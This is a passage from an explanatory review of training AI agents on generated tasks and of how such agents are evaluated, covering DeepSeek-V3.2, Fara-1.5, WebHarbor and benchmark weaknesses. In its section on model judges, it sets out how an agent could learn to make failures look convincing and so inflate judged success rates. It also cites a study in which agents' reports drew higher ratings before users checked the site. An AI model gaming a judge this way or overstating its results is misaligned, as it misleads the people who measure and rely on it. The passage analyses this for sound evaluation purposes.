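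On the telecoms part, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.2, slightly above the 37.7 of the large Qwen model that wrote its tasks. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 44.7. These models learned from their own attempts, so they weren't limited to copying what the large model could do. The large model still scored higher on most of the other tests.

τ²-bench and BFCL are still simulations, with their own tools and databases. "Real skills" in the paper's title therefore means skills that carried over to independently designed tests. Lyu and colleagues didn't connect the agent to a working airline or shop.

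*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a much larger model. For each kind of task, such as planning a trip, an agent collects data and writes tools for using it. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves it, and another that checks the solution. The solution program can reach the data only through the tools. The agent repeatedly makes the task harder, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, asks for a three-day itinerary in which the budget for meals and attractions depends on the price of the hotel.

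DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These tasks were still hard, and on a sample of 50, an earlier version of the model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%.

The researchers then trained a fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.2 with reinforcement learning on only these tasks. They switched off its long reasoning to rule that out as an explanation for the results. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test whether models can use software through a common standard for connecting tools. DeepSeek charts the gains but doesn't give exact figures. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents covered only code and search, showed no such improvement on these tests.

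This is good evidence that practice with invented tools can transfer to other tools, but weaker evidence that generated tasks are better than human-written ones, because the two models had different training histories and DeepSeek doesn't report matching the amount of practice. In the final DeepSeek-V3.2, models also wrote the 50,275 search tasks, so the difference may come from the range of tools. That would agree with the finding in *DIVE* that practice limited to web research transferred poorly to specialised tools.

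### Tests that resemble the training

GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of WebVoyager's test tasks using self-instruct, though people checked them. An agent trained on tasks from a similar generator has practised the kinds of request that language models tend to generate. It could do well on WebVoyager partly for that reason, but do less well on requests that no model would generate.

If resemblance between training and test tasks explained much of the gains, training should help much more on WebVoyager than on Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks mostly come from people. Fara-1.5 gained more points over Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web, but WebVoyager scores were already high and had less room to rise, so the percentage drop in failures is a better comparison. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 had 49% fewer failures than Fara-7B on WebVoyager and 44% fewer on Online-Mind2Web. The agent trained on WebHarbor's copies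 had 53% and 44% fewer failures, respectively, than its starting model. The two tests differ in other ways too, but these figures suggest that resemblance explains at most a small part of the gains.

Language models also partly influenced the two tests. Some Online-Mind2Web tasks come from Mind2Web, whose task writers had seen sample tasks generated by ChatGPT.

Model judges are a bigger problem because they can share the errors of the models that selected the training data. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 15% of failures. An agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks will appear to succeed on

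$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 15\% = 45\%$$

If training teaches the agent to make its failures look more convincing, the judge might accept 30% of them. The measured success rate would then rise to 54% even if the real rate did not improve.

In *WebHarbor*, GPT-4.1 both provided the training reward and graded the WebVoyager test. This may exaggerate how much the agent trained on copies and OpenWebRL-4B each improved, but it doesn't favor one over the other, because both trained with the same reward. The Online-Mind2Web gain is somewhat more reliable because a different model, o4-mini, graded that test. Awadallah and colleagues filtered live-site trajectories for Fara-1.5 with a judging method from the same work that supplied the judge for WebTailBench. The tasks, the filter and the grading all came from closely related systems, although the agent still scored lowest on WebTailBench.

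Fixed programs avoid this problem but make other mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with outdated tasks, records that omit the decisive screen, and scoring rules that reject valid alternatives. Where practical, it makes sense to use both a program and a model judge, and have people inspect the cases where the two disagree.

### What the tests leave out

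Excluding blocked websites gives a better measure of an agent's skill but a worse estimate of how often it will be useful. In the *WebHarbor* experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. If an agent solved 70.4% of the remaining 62%, it would complete about 44% of all tasks. The rate for real users could be higher or lower if sites treat an agent in someone's own browser differently from one in a research system.

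Tests also simplify interaction with the user. When Fara-1.5 asks a question in an automated test, it always receives the same reply, an instruction to continue without inventing information or taking a step that needs permission. The scores therefore don't measure whether its questions are useful or whether it acts properly on the answers.

### Real users

No public study seems to have had real users try two agents that differed only in their training tasks. Awadallah and colleagues mention internal user studies in which people found Fara-1.5 smoother to use than its predecessor and felt more in control. They don't report the number of participants or any measurements.

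*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a much larger test with real people. Taobao Live, a Chinese live-shopping service, gave about 395,000 visitors a new version of its digital-avatar system, while about 1.58 million used the old one. The new version led to more product-page views per visitor. But the company changed the model, the surrounding software and the way it routed requests, so the test can't isolate the effect of training, let alone that of generated tasks. Page views also don't measure whether the agent gave people what they wanted.

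Asking users whether they were satisfied would not answer the question either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users rated an agent's work from 1 to 5, once when it reported back and again after they had checked the website. On failed tasks that were supposed to change something on a site, the average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.39. Some of these agents had correctly stopped because the user had asked only for a draft, but the second rating still penalised them. A study with real users would therefore need to record what each person authorised, what the agent said it did, and what changed on the site.
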